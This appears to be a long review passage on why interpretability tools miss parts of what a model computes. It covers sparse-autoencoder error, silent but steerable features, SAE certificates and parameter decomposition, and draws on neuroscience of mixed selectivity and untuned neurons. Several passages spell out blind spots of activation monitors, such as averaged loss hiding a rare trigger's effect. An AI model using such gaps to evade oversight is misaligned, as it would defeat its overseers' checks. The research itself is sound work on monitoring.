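The error in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction has a linear and a nonlinear part, and both affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the reconstruction, which raised the model's loss. Adding back either part of the error then lowered the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. The whole error therefore counts as an undescribed component.

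A 2024 experiment by Wes Gurnee, which Engels and colleagues discuss, had made the error look worse than that. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random points equally far from the original activations. The reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. This could mean that SAEs tend to drop whatever the model relies on most.

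The random points were probably an unfair comparison. Suppose the model uses only half of the directions. A random error has half of its squared length in directions that don't matter, while an SAE's error stays mostly within the directions that real activations use. The SAE's error therefore does more damage, even if it is no worse than any other error in those directions. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared in later experiments, which took the direction of the random error from the difference between two real activations.

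One of these follow-ups, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), stretched SAE errors to many different lengths and found that those of ordinary SAEs did about as much damage as its improved random baseline. Errors from SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, instead of its activations, did little damage up to a length of about 50, then suddenly did a lot. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved an activation step by step towards another real activation, or towards the SAE's reconstruction of that activation. The output changed fastest after about 41 steps in both cases, compared with 52 steps for a random target.

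These results remove the main reason to think that SAEs selectively lose what matters most, but the error could well still carry content. It does as much damage as the difference between two real activations, and that difference includes whatever distinguishes the two texts.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model's active features influenced one another and the answer on a single prompt. The influences would not sum correctly without the reconstruction error, so researchers usually add it as an "error node" for each layer and token, with a value taken from the model's actual run on that prompt. An error node has arrows leading out, because the error influences later features, but it has no label and normally no arrows leading in.

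In the two-number example, the feature node contributes (10, 0) and the error node contributes (0, 1). The later unit responds only to the second number, so all of its relevant input comes from the error node. Someone reading the graph could at least see that something unexplained had made the unit fire.

Engels and colleagues complain that circuit analysis relies on large noise terms of this kind. They could predict up to about 10% of the total error from the SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the model. Researchers might therefore be able to draw a few arrows into the error nodes, but most of the error would still have no known source.

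### Features with a name and no effect

An SAE can also fail in a part of the activation that it appears to cover. In Bal's toy network, for example, some dictionary entries never fired when their feature was present. The count of such entries in the badly trained SAE, 17 out of 22 (77% in the paper's abstract), needs correction because Bal paired each feature with its nearest entry, however distant, and only about 11% of the pairs in SAEs of this kind met the paper's own standard for a match. In a later run, 18 of the bad SAE's 22 pairs met the standard, and 3 of those 18 entries never fired. The good SAE again had 2 such entries out of 22.

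A stricter standard for matches wouldn't remove these failures. Both silent entries in the good SAE pointed almost exactly along their feature's line, with a cosine similarity above 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. They could also be used for steering. When Bal forced one to be active in the negative direction, the output for its feature rose by 310 times the average change in the other features. Ablating the same entry did nothing, since it was already at zero. A monitor may therefore be unable to read a feature that can steer the model. As a remedy, Bal suggests showing the SAE only a few hundred inputs that contain the feature and counting how often the entry fires.

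A small reconstruction error also does not guarantee that the features are right. In a toy model from *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE restricted to too few active features blended features that tended to occur together. It reconstructed activations better than an SAE with the true features under the same restriction, so choosing the SAE with the lowest error would have selected the wrong one.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) found a similar disconnect in a real model, Gemma 3 1B. It compared six SAEs at one place in the model and tested how well the effects of separate features predicted their joint effect. Across three tasks, the FVU had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and −0.01) with how often the prediction got the direction of the joint effect wrong. A direct measure of how far the effects were from additive correlated more strongly, at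 0.27 to 0.43. Anyone checking an SAE for monitoring should therefore test its effect on behaviour directly rather than rely on the FVU.

### Certifying an SAE

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a formal test of whether an SAE preserves a model's ability to predict text. They insert the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, run the remaining layers as usual, and calculate an upper limit on the original model's loss:

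model's loss ≤ loss with the SAE inserted + average change in loss + Δ × η

Here η is the chance that a new text needs a feature absent from a calibration sample, and Δ is the largest possible change in loss. The full certificate adds a safety margin that shrinks as the number of test texts grows. An SAE passes if the limit is lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability.

For Llama 3 8B, both Δ and the loss from guessing are about 16.97 bits. At layer 30, near the end of the model, the limit without the safety margin is 6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 = 7.17 bits, which passes easily. At layer 4 it is 15.713 + 10.422 + 0.153 = 26.29 bits, which could not pass with any amount of test data. The same is true of layers 8, 12 and 16. With the SAE inserted at layer 4, the model's top choice for the next word-piece matched the original's less than 1% of the time, compared with 67% at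 layer 30.

Depth mattered much less in GPT-2 small, so this severe failure isn't a general rule for early layers. It may also partly reflect the test, which kept only the strongest features on each token even if the SAE had been trained to work differently. Still, a monitor that relied on the same features at layer 4 would have only a very poor approximation of what the model uses.

A pass is less informative, because giving every token equal probability is an easy baseline to beat and because the certificate measures average loss, which can hide a large effect on a few texts. If the SAE erased the effect of a trigger phrase that occurs in one text in 10,000, the average would change by at most 0.0017 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that their certificate does not show whether individual features mean what their labels suggest, which matters most for monitoring.

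### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to avoid having an unexplained remainder. It splits up the model's weights, the fixed numbers that turn one activation into the next, instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tested a version on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each of its 24 main weight matrices as a sum:

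W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + D

Each part measures how far the activation points along one direction, v, and outputs a corresponding amount of another direction, u. D is whatever the parts fail to reproduce, so the parts and D together sum to the original weights by definition. Training is meant to keep D small and to make as few parts as possible matter for each token.

A second network estimates which components matter. Training then turns the others down by varying amounts and penalises any change in the output. The 2026 version also searches for the most damaging combinations. This test is stricter than ablating one component at a time. In the earlier example, three components feed one unit, which stops firing only if two or more of them are removed. Under this test, at least two of the three must count as important.

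The language model ended up with 9,972 parts in use, of which about 205 mattered on an average word-piece. Removing only D raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.72. The model had reached a loss of 2.72 after 82% of its training, so D accounts for as much improvement as the last 18% of training. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts that the second network marked as relevant, the loss was 2.94, which the model had reached after about 12% of its training. Most of the model's later improvement therefore depends on parts that the second network marked as irrelevant to the word-piece being processed.

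Turning down some of those parts together can also do great damage to the model's predictions. A short search for harmful ways to do this changed the predictions moderately (a divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change), while a search 16 times as long raised the divergence to 40. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but they doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because a determined search can exploit random interference that would rarely matter in practice.

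A decomposition can sum exactly to a model's original weights and still contain no information about how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine giving each training text its own part, with weights chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text, and then adding one more part so that the total matches the original weights. Every output would be correct, but the result would be a lookup table. Their training method rules out this extreme case because turning on the parts for other texts would spoil the output.

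Decomposition doesn't ensure that every remaining part has a functional description. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw parts that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input was positive or negative, and they added a penalty to discourage this. Their automatic labels also didn't mention that two parts responded mainly to tokens near the start of a text. D has no label and can be more complicated than any other part. Knowing what each part reads and writes isn't enough to determine how the parts combine inside the MLP neurons, where the effect of one can depend on which others are active.

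## Neurons that respond to combinations

Neuroscientists found components without a clear job long before AI researchers did. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that supports planning and the use of rules, respond to different things in different tasks. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out that training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. If every neuron had a single job, a monkey could learn only two or three tasks before it ran out of prefrontal neurons. The researchers conclude that many neurons have several jobs, a property they call mixed selectivity.

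Research on these neurons matters for monitoring because it explains how a group of them can carry information that a description of any one would miss.

### Pure, linear and nonlinear mixing

Suppose a mouse smells banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and later finds one of the two fruits. The smell is a sign that the matching fruit is safe, so the mouse should eat what it finds only if the two match. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, use this situation to explain how neurons can combine variables. Let a be 1 if the smell was strawberry and 0 if it was banana, and let b be the same for the fruit. A neuron's average activity in the four possible cases then always fits the form

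activity = k + p·a + q·b + r·a·b

A neuron with pure selectivity depends on only one of the variables, so r and either p or q are zero. In a linear mixed neuron, p and q are both nonzero but r is zero, so the two effects add. In a nonlinear mixed neuron, r is nonzero, so the effect of one variable depends on the other. Researchers estimate these numbers by regression and check whether the product term improves predictions on new trials.

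Suppose a nonlinear mixed neuron's activity is 2 + 5a + 3b − 6ab, where a is 1 after a strawberry smell and 0 after a banana smell, and b is 1 when the fruit is a strawberry and 0 otherwise. Its activity is 2 when both variables are 0, 7 when only a is 1, 5 when only b is 1, and 4 when both are 1. Changing b from 0 to 1 raises the activity by 3 after a banana smell and lowers it by 3 after a strawberry smell. These changes cancel in the average, which is 4.5 for either value of b, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the neuron ignores the fruit. If noise makes 4 and 5 hard to tell apart, a researcher can't tell from this neuron alone which smell came before a strawberry.

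The formula is a good functional description when there are two variables, but with 20 yes/no variables, such a formula has more than a million terms, and a researcher would need to know all 20 variables to write it down.

Some nonlinear neurons are easy to describe. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* (Taylor and Xu, 2024) gives the example of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires for one combination of features, such as those of a particular actress, but not for any of the features separately. Neurons that combine objects and tasks in seemingly random ways are hard to describe, but their responses are stable, so they are not just noise.

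The classification also depends on which variables the researcher picked. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is linear mixed if the researcher treats written and spoken praise as separate variables, but pure if the variable is total praise. Some neurons may lack a description only because nobody has tried the right variable. That is unlikely to explain most of them, since Tye and colleagues regard pure selectivity as the exception in the cortex, found mainly where sensory signals enter and motor commands leave. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) reports that recordings show little linear mixing, and "mixed selectivity" usually means the nonlinear kind.

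### Sixteen groupings of four cases

Nonlinear mixing is useful because of what the next neuron can do with it. To a first approximation, a neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. A linear probe works the same way. There are 16 ways to divide four cases into "fire" and "don't fire", and a weighted sum of two pure neurons, a and b, can produce 14 of them:

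- firing always or never (2)
- firing in exactly one case (4)
- firing in all cases but one (4)
- following a, b or the opposite of either (4)

The mouse needs the remaining two. One is firing when the smell and the fruit differ, called exclusive or (XOR), and the other is firing when they match. To see why XOR is impossible, call the weights w and v. The two cases where the variables differ give totals of w and v, which add up to w + v. The two cases where they match give 0 and w + v, which add up to the same amount. XOR requires both of the first totals to be above the threshold and both of the others to be below it, but then the first pair would have to add up to more.

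A linear mixed neuron doesn't help, because its activity is already a weighted sum of a and b. But suppose there is a third neuron, c = a·b, which fires only when both variables are 1. Then

XOR = a + b − 2c

This gives 0 when both variables are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are. The other groupings follow because each case now has a formula that equals 1 in that case and 0 in the others: c, a − c, b − c, and 1 − a − b + c. Adding the formulas for the cases that should make the neuron fire produces any of the 16 groupings. Geometrically, the four cases start as the corners of a flat rectangle, and c lifts one corner out of the plane, which takes the population's activity from two dimensions to three.

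The advantage of mixing variables grows quickly with the number of variables. For three yes/no variables, a weighted sum of pure neurons can produce 104 of 256 groupings. For four, it can produce only 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3%. But the number of neurons needed for mixing also grows quickly. Tye and colleagues note that mixing V variables in every possible way takes about 2^V neurons, or 1,048,576 for 20 variables. If the 20 variables belong to two separate tasks with ten each, 2,048 neurons are enough. Tye and colleagues suggest that brain rhythms and chemical signals help select which variables to mix at a given moment.

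### The 2013 memory experiment

The best-known evidence that real neurons respond to combinations comes from a 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews. Monkeys saw two objects one after the other and had to remember both objects and their order. They then had to recognise the sequence on some trials and recall it on others. With four possible first objects, three possible second ones and two kinds of test, there were 24 conditions.

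Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimension of the population's activity by testing how many yes/no groupings of the conditions a linear classifier could read from it, as in the example with 16 groupings. Because individual neurons are noisy, the researchers enlarged the recorded population by resampling from it. The enlarged population reached the highest dimension that the number of conditions allowed, while a simulated population of equally noisy pure neurons did not. Resampling assumes that unrecorded neurons mix variables much as the recorded ones do. That assumption is plausible, but it makes the maximum an extrapolation.

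They also removed each neuron's average preference for one aspect of the task, such as the kind of test, and could still decode that aspect from the population. The XOR example shows how this is possible. Let x be a neuron that fires when a and b differ. Its average activity is 0.5 whether a is 0 or 1, so it has no preference for a. But when b is 0, x equals a, and when b is 1, x is the opposite of a. Someone who reads both x and b can work out a exactly:

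a = x + b − 2·x·b

No weighted sum of x and b can recover a without error, because each neuron has the same average for both values of a, and so does any weighted sum of them. A reader must use the other variables to decide how to interpret x.

When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimension of the activity collapsed. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports something similar in mice that had to combine two cues to choose a turn. In the retrosplenial cortex, the average neuron carried 86% less information about the XOR of the cues when the mouse chose wrongly. The mice took about as long on these trials as on correct ones, so they had probably not just stopped paying attention.

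Neither result comes from an ablation, so a third factor could have disrupted both the neural activity and the choice. In the mouse task, the correct turn is also the XOR, so it is hard to tell a neuron that computes the rule from one that reflects the planned movement. Still, these findings count against treating a component as bookkeeping just because nobody can describe it, since the hard-to-describe activity carried information about the current trial and deteriorated on the same trials as behaviour.

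### Separating cases and generalising to new ones

A population that can separate every case may be bad at treating similar cases alike. Neuroscientists test this by training a decoder on some conditions and using it on others. In an example from *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024), a decoder learns to distinguish circles from triangles using only red shapes, then has to classify blue ones.

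The XOR neuron can make this test fail. Suppose a population has neurons for a and b and a third that fires at strength s when they differ. Someone trains a probe for a using only cases where b is 0. In those cases the third neuron agrees with a perfectly, so a standard probe, which puts its boundary as far as possible from both groups, uses both neurons. It calculates

score = a + s²·x

where x is 1 if a and b differ and 0 otherwise. In training, the scores are 0 and 1 + s², and the boundary lies halfway between them. When b is 1, the third neuron's signal reverses. The score is now 1 for cases where a is 1, and s² for cases where it is 0. If s is 1, both scores are 1 and the probe is useless. If s is 0.5, the scores are 1 and 0.25, on the correct sides of the boundary at 0.625, but the gap between them has shrunk from 1.25 to 0.75. The probe still works, but less noise is enough to make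 it fail.

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) examines how learning affects this trade-off. Two macaques saw a blue or green circle followed by a square or diamond. They got a reward only after blue with square or green with diamond. The animals only had to keep their gaze steady, but they showed what they had learned by looking away more often when no reward was coming. The researchers recorded 376 neurons, starting with the first session.

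Early in training, decoders could read the colour, the shape and the XOR of the two, and the neurons' preferences resembled a random mixture. Later, the colour, the shape and the shape's width, which was irrelevant to the reward, became harder to read, but the XOR did not. Two colours, two shapes and two widths make eight kinds of trial, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. The average decoding accuracy over all 35 divisions fell with learning, as one would expect if the population's activity had lost dimensions.

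A second experiment added pink and khaki, which followed the same rule as the original colours. Wójcik and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the rewarded shape using one pair of colours, then tested it on the other pair. Its accuracy improved as learning progressed, even though a decoder trained and tested on the same colours was equally accurate early and late. The information was available from the start, but the neurons gradually came to represent it the same way for both pairs. A probe that works on its training examples can therefore fail on new ones if the same information is represented differently there.

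These results seem to conflict with those of Rigotti and colleagues, whose monkeys had already learned their task but still had neural activity of the highest possible dimension. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain the conflict. Other experiments often teach a task in pieces, or make a variable relevant in one block of trials and irrelevant in the next, which gives the animal a reason to keep track of every variable. They also acknowledge that an animal can memorise the answers to a simple XOR task, while harder tasks may keep the dimension high. The training explanation is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it by varying only the training. The study also used only two animals, and the researchers could not follow any single neuron over the course of learning because the electrodes moved before every session.

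### How this differs from superposition

AI researchers have sometimes treated mixed selectivity as the same thing as polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) calls mixed selectivity the neuroscientists' name for polysemanticity. In both cases one neuron's activity is ambiguous and other neurons resolve the ambiguity. In the paper's example, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron for cars can fire only when A and B are both active. If each contributes 1 and the threshold is 1.5, a cat ear alone won't make the car neuron fire, because it activates only A.

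But a picture with a cat and a dog would set it off by mistake. The arrangement works only if the unrelated features seldom appear together, which is the usual assumption behind superposition. Studies of mixed selectivity don't normally make this assumption, because every variable has a value on every trial, so there is always a smell and a fruit.

The proposed benefits differ too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that superposition concerns how many features can be recovered from an activation of fixed size, while mixed selectivity concerns how many dimensions a population's activity has. Superposition can fit two features into one dimension by using a single number that is positive when the first feature is present and negative when the second is. If both features are rare, a readout that cuts off negative values can recover the first almost perfectly, and one that flips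 the sign before doing this can recover the second. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Nonlinear mixing instead spreads two variables over three dimensions, so a linear readout can do more.

Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. The review describes a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma in which additive mixing reduced how accurately a reader could estimate two stimuli. In some simulations, mixing reduced accuracy more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did. Rigotti and colleagues asked a different question, whether a reader could classify combinations of variables, so the two results do not conflict. Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks that require some function of the stimuli rather than each stimulus separately.

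The distinction affects what a better dictionary of features could achieve. An SAE is a natural tool for undoing superposition. It could also learn a combination such as "strawberry smell and strawberry fruit" as a separate feature, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each new yes/no variable. According to the review, polysemantic neurons can have other causes, even in networks with spare capacity, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

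### Reading a group without describing its members

In the four-case example, a probe with three weights and a threshold can read any grouping, and whoever trains it doesn't need to know what c does. A monitor could therefore cover neurons that no one has described. But the trainer has to label the cases, which means choosing one of the 16 groupings in advance. For the monkeys' 24 conditions, there are about 16.8 million groupings. Rigotti and colleagues could decode the kind of test because they had designed the experiment and knew which test each trial used. Someone with the same recordings but no record of the trials couldn't have trained that decoder.

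High dimension also makes a probe more likely to read something the network never uses, because it makes every grouping readable. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Marks reports a similar result in the language model LLaMA-2-13B, where linear probes could read the XOR of features with no obvious connection, such as whether a text contained "true" and whether it contained "banana". One reply proposed that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, which would leave a small but consistent trace for a probe to detect. The XORs would then be a side effect. Another reply suggested that early layers compute many combinations in case later layers need them, which resembles the flexible coding that neuroscientists attribute to the prefrontal cortex.

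Marks worried that these XORs should stop probes from generalising, for the same reason as in the example where s is 1. In practice probes often generalise, and most people in the discussion expected XORs to have weaker signals than plain features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a reason based on a toy network. Reading an XOR in that network takes a weight vector about 2.4 times as long as reading one of the original features does. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe tends to use the plain feature. This corresponds to a small s, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

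A probe can also miss a variable that researchers are looking for. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) compared linear probes with quadratic ones, which can also multiply activations. Its synthetic tasks confirmed that quadratic probes can read properties that linear ones cannot. For example, when x and b jointly determine a, computing a requires the product x·b. On a language task that required comparing two word-pieces, a simple kind of quadratic probe raised the ranking score by 17 to 20 percentage points in Pythia models of several sizes.

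A more powerful probe may learn to compute the answer itself, which makes its success weaker evidence about the network. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable values, while a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million. Lee and Kondor's simpler version avoids most of this problem by multiplying just two weighted sums, but it still needs labels and can't read some combinations.

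Researchers can learn something about a population of neurons without knowing which variable to look for. Tye and colleagues point out that its dimension doesn't depend on the researcher's choice of variables. In the macaques, the direction along which average activity varied most accounted for 47% of the variation across conditions early in training and 58% at the end. An observer who didn't know about the XOR rule could have noticed that change and concluded that the activity was becoming organized around some variable, but would have needed the trial records to identify it.

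## Neurons with no apparent tuning

Some neurons' activity doesn't seem to depend on anything in an experiment. To measure a neuron's tuning, neuroscientists present each stimulus many times and compare the neuron's average activity across stimuli. If the averages are about the same, the neuron is untuned. In several of the recordings discussed here, more than half of the neurons failed tests of this kind. Researchers often leave these neurons out of their analyses.

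Untuned neurons are the brain's closest match to undescribed model components, and there are three main explanations for them. The neuron may track noise that it shares with tuned neurons, which allows other cells to subtract that noise. It may carry information about the stimulus in a form that average activity doesn't show, such as the timing of its spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send). Or it may respond to something the experimenter never presented. In the first case, the neuron only helps other cells remove noise, but in the other two it carries information that the researcher has missed.

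### Subtracting shared noise

A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial. Neuroscientists call this variation noise, and they call it a noise correlation when two neurons tend to vary together. Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2014), in *The Sign Rule and Beyond*, studied how noise correlations affect what a group of neurons can convey. One of their measures is linear Fisher information, which describes how easily a weighted sum of the neurons' activity can distinguish two similar stimuli:

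I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

Here f′ lists each neuron's slope, which is the change in its average activity per small change in the stimulus. Σ is a table of the noise, with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. For a single neuron, the formula reduces to the squared slope divided by the variance. For a group, it measures the change in average activity relative to the noise, accounting for how much noise the neurons share. The best estimate of the stimulus from a weighted sum has a variance of 1/I.

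Take two neurons that each have a noise variance of 1. One is tuned, with a slope of 1, and the other is untuned, with a slope of 0. If their noise correlation is ρ, the formula gives

I = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

When ρ is 0, the information is 1, the same as for the tuned neuron alone. When ρ is 0.8, it is 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

The untuned neuron helps because its activity indicates the noise on that trial. Subtracting 0.8 times its activity from the tuned neuron's leaves the slope at 1, since the subtracted part doesn't depend on the stimulus. But the variance falls from 1 to 0.36, so the typical error falls from 1 to 0.6. A sound engineer can clean up a recording in the same way, using a second microphone that picks up only the background hum.

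A second tuned neuron would be less useful here. If both neurons have a slope of 1 and their noise correlation is 0.8, the information is 2/(1 + 0.8), or about 1.1, because subtracting one response from the other removes signal along with the noise. Hu and colleagues proved more generally that noise correlations help such pairs when they have the opposite sign to the correlation between the neurons' tuning. An untuned neuron has no tuning to correlate, so a noise correlation of −0.8 helps as much as one of 0.8. Joel Zylberberg proposed in 2017 that real untuned neurons might contribute to sensory coding through such correlations.

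A correlation of 0.8 is very strong, and at 0.1 the untuned neuron adds only 1% to the information. Weak correlations matter much more in large groups. Suppose 100 tuned neurons, each with a slope of 1, share a single source of noise that gives every pair a correlation of 0.1. Their joint information is only about 9, compared with 100 if their noise were independent, because averaging the neurons can't remove noise that they all share. Adding 100 untuned neurons with the same noise source and the same correlations raises the joint information to about 58, because the average of the untuned neurons is a good guide to the shared noise even though each one alone is not.

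### Recordings from fish and mice

The most direct evidence for noise removal comes from a fish that finds objects by sensing distortions in its own electric field. Haggard and Chacron (2024), in *Non-responsive neurons improve population coding of object location*, recorded many neurons at once in the fish's midbrain with an object at different places around its body. About 65% of the neurons seemed not to respond. Including them still raised the Fisher information about the object's location, and further analysis showed that the gain came from reducing the responsive neurons' noise. In a mathematical model, the effect occurred only when responses differed between neurons and correlations weakened with distance.

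That requirement fits their earlier work on the same species. Haggard and Chacron (2023), in *Coding of object location by heterogeneous neural populations with spatially dependent correlations*, found that correlated activity would have harmed the coding of location more if it had not depended on position. So how much untuned neurons help, if at all, depends on how noise is correlated across the population. Fisher information measures what an ideal decoder could extract, and the fish's brain may extract less.

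In *Functional triplet motifs underlie accurate predictions of single-trial responses*, Dechery and MacLean (2018) imaged large groups of tuned and untuned neurons in the mouse visual cortex and used the correlations between them to predict each neuron's response on a single trial. MacLean's laboratory later reanalysed recordings from these mice, which had watched striped patterns drift in 12 directions. About 40% of the neurons were untuned. After removing each neuron's average response and the overall level of activity, the researchers linked neurons whose remaining activity rose and fell together. Untuned neurons tended to be at the centre of the resulting networks, with strong links to one another and to the rest of the group.

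The laboratory then tested whether these links contained information about direction. It built a simulated network from the links for each direction, generated spikes from each network, and trained a decoder to identify the direction from the spikes. Scrambling the decoder's weights for untuned neurons hurt its performance about as much as scrambling those for the same number of tuned ones. This is suggestive, but the spikes came from a simulation, not the mice. Because each direction had its own network, the decoder may partly have learned to recognise accidental differences between the 12 networks.

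Tuning still matters a good deal in the visual cortex. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* describes the effect of removing single neurons from recorded groups. In large groups, neurons with sharper tuning contributed much more information, but in small groups tuning made hardly any difference. A neuron that responds to only one of eight directions is very informative about that direction but leaves a decoder to guess among the other seven, so it is most useful when other neurons cover those. This is compatible with the fish results because untuned neurons can improve a group's accuracy even if they contribute less than the best-tuned ones.

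### Information in the timing of spikes

An untuned neuron can also carry information about the stimulus by itself, which noise removal can't explain. This can happen if the neuron fires at the same average rate for every stimulus but with a different rhythm. For example, it might fire every 100 milliseconds after one tone, and alternate between gaps of 20 and 180 milliseconds after another. Both patterns average ten spikes a second, so a researcher who only counts spikes sees no difference, even though the gaps are enough to identify the tone.

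*Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* (Insanally, Carcea and colleagues, 2019) tested for such a code in 15 rats. The rats learned to poke their nose into a port for food when they heard one tone and to ignore six others. The researchers recorded from the auditory cortex and a frontal area, and found that silencing either region with a drug impaired performance. They classed a cell as "non-classically responsive" if the tones changed its average spike count by less than 0.1 and its firing did not build up or die down before the rat responded. Of the cells recorded, 64 of 103 in the auditory cortex and 43 of 74 in the frontal area met both criteria.

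For each cell, they collected the gaps between spikes on trials with the target tone and on trials with other tones. A decoder started each trial with even odds that the tone was the target and adjusted them after every gap. If a 70-millisecond gap were 1.2 times as common after the target tone, seeing one would multiply the odds in favour of the target by 1.2, and ten such gaps would raise the probability from 50% to about 86%. In one real cell, gaps of 50 to 100 milliseconds were evidence for the target, while both shorter and longer gaps were evidence against it, so no single cut-off between fast and slow firing could have separated the two kinds of trial.

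The decoder detected significant information about the type of tone in 28 of the 107 non-classically responsive cells, and about the rat's choice in 32. Among the other 70 cells, the counts were 39 and 43, which are roughly twice as high as proportions. Even if no cell was in both groups, at least 47 of the 107 had no detectable information about either the tone or the choice. Spike timing therefore accounts for some of the untuned cells but leaves many unexplained.

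Insanally and colleagues compared their spike-timing decoder with a standard decoder based on firing rates. The spike-timing decoder generally did better, and the two were right on largely unrelated sets of trials, which suggests that they used different information. The improvement was not statistically significant for the non-classically responsive frontal cells, so the case for a separate timing code is stronger in the auditory cortex.

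The activity of small groups of cells recorded together predicted the rat's mistakes better when more of the cells were non-classically responsive. On correct trials, a given gap between spikes came to indicate the same tone or choice across the cells in a group, but on error trials this mostly did not happen. The study also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which rats switched between a rule based on a sound's location and one based on its pitch. Cells whose firing rate did not reflect the current rule carried more information about it in their spike timing than cells whose rate did.

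These findings make it unlikely that the cells were idle, but they do not prove that the rats used the timing code, because the drug silenced whole regions instead of only the untuned cells. Recordings from single neurons showed that some respond differently to inputs with similar rates but different timing, so the brain could plausibly read a timing code.

### Weak tuning and missing variables

A neuron can also fail a tuning test because its tuning is too weak to detect. *Contributions of cortical neuron firing patterns, synaptic connectivity, and plasticity* offers "weakly rate-modulated" as an alternative name for non-classically responsive neurons. A group of weakly tuned neurons can carry much more information than a group of untuned ones. A neuron with a slope of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1 has an information of 0.01. If 100 such neurons have independent noise, they are together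 as informative as one neuron with a slope of 1 and the same noise variance, although each would probably fail the test.

Lee, James and colleagues found something similar in mice in *Hierarchical Summary Statistics Encoding Across Primary Visual and Posterior Parietal Cortices* (2026). The mice watched 500 moving dots and turned a wheel to report which of two categories the average direction belonged to. In the harder displays, the dots moved in random directions within a range of 90, 180 or 270 degrees around the average. Only about a third of the neurons in the primary visual cortex met the criteria for direction selectivity, and even fewer did in the parietal cortex, a later stage of processing.

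Lee and colleagues grouped all the neurons by the direction each one responded to most, however weakly, and averaged the responses in each group. The average was highest for neurons whose preferred direction was close to the one on the screen, even when the analysis included only the more weakly tuned half of the neurons. Sorting neurons by preference can create a false peak if the same trials provide both the preferences and the responses, but the result for the full population held up when the researchers split the trials in half at random.

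The mouse study supports the idea that many neurons each carry a small part of the code, but it provides little evidence about noise removal. Its method adds up weak preferences without using noise correlations, so a neuron with a slope of exactly zero would contribute nothing. In the visual cortex, mice did better at the task when the population's direction signal was stronger (a correlation of 0.51). In the parietal cortex, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant.

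A neuron can also appear untuned because it is strongly tuned to something the test leaves out. Researchers usually measure tuning in auditory neurons by playing tones of different frequencies. *Neurons along the auditory pathway exhibit a hierarchical organization of prediction error* describes a group of neurons whose responses to frequency were too disorganised to measure this way. On an index of how strongly a neuron responds to a tone that violates expectations, these neurons had a median of 0.31, compared with 0.024 for the tuned neurons. The frequency test did not measure this sensitivity to a tone's context, so the neurons looked untuned.

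The result of a tuning test can also depend on what the animal has learned. Panniello, Gillon and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, imaged the touch area of the brain in mice learning to find a pole with their whiskers. Early in training, the activity of 16% of individual neurons distinguished the pole's two positions better than chance, and by the end this had risen to 24%. The share whose activity predicted the mouse's choice rose from 7% to 20%. In the auditory cortex, *Dynamic gating of perceptual flexibility by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* likewise reports that learning preferentially recruited non-classically responsive cells. A neuron that looks untuned in one session may therefore become responsive as the animal learns the task.

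A neuron that falls silent during a stimulus may still be able to affect behaviour. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited* (2024) reports that researchers could enhance perception by recruiting neurons that sensory input normally suppresses. Ablating such a neuron while it was silent would have changed nothing, so the usual test of causal importance would have missed it. Ablation would also miss a language model unit that is inactive on every text in the test set.

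### Selectivity and importance in artificial networks

AI researchers have tested directly whether the units with the clearest tuning are the ones a network needs. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind measured how selective each unit in several image-recognition networks was for one class of image, such as dogs. Their index was

selectivity = (average for the preferred class − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two averages)

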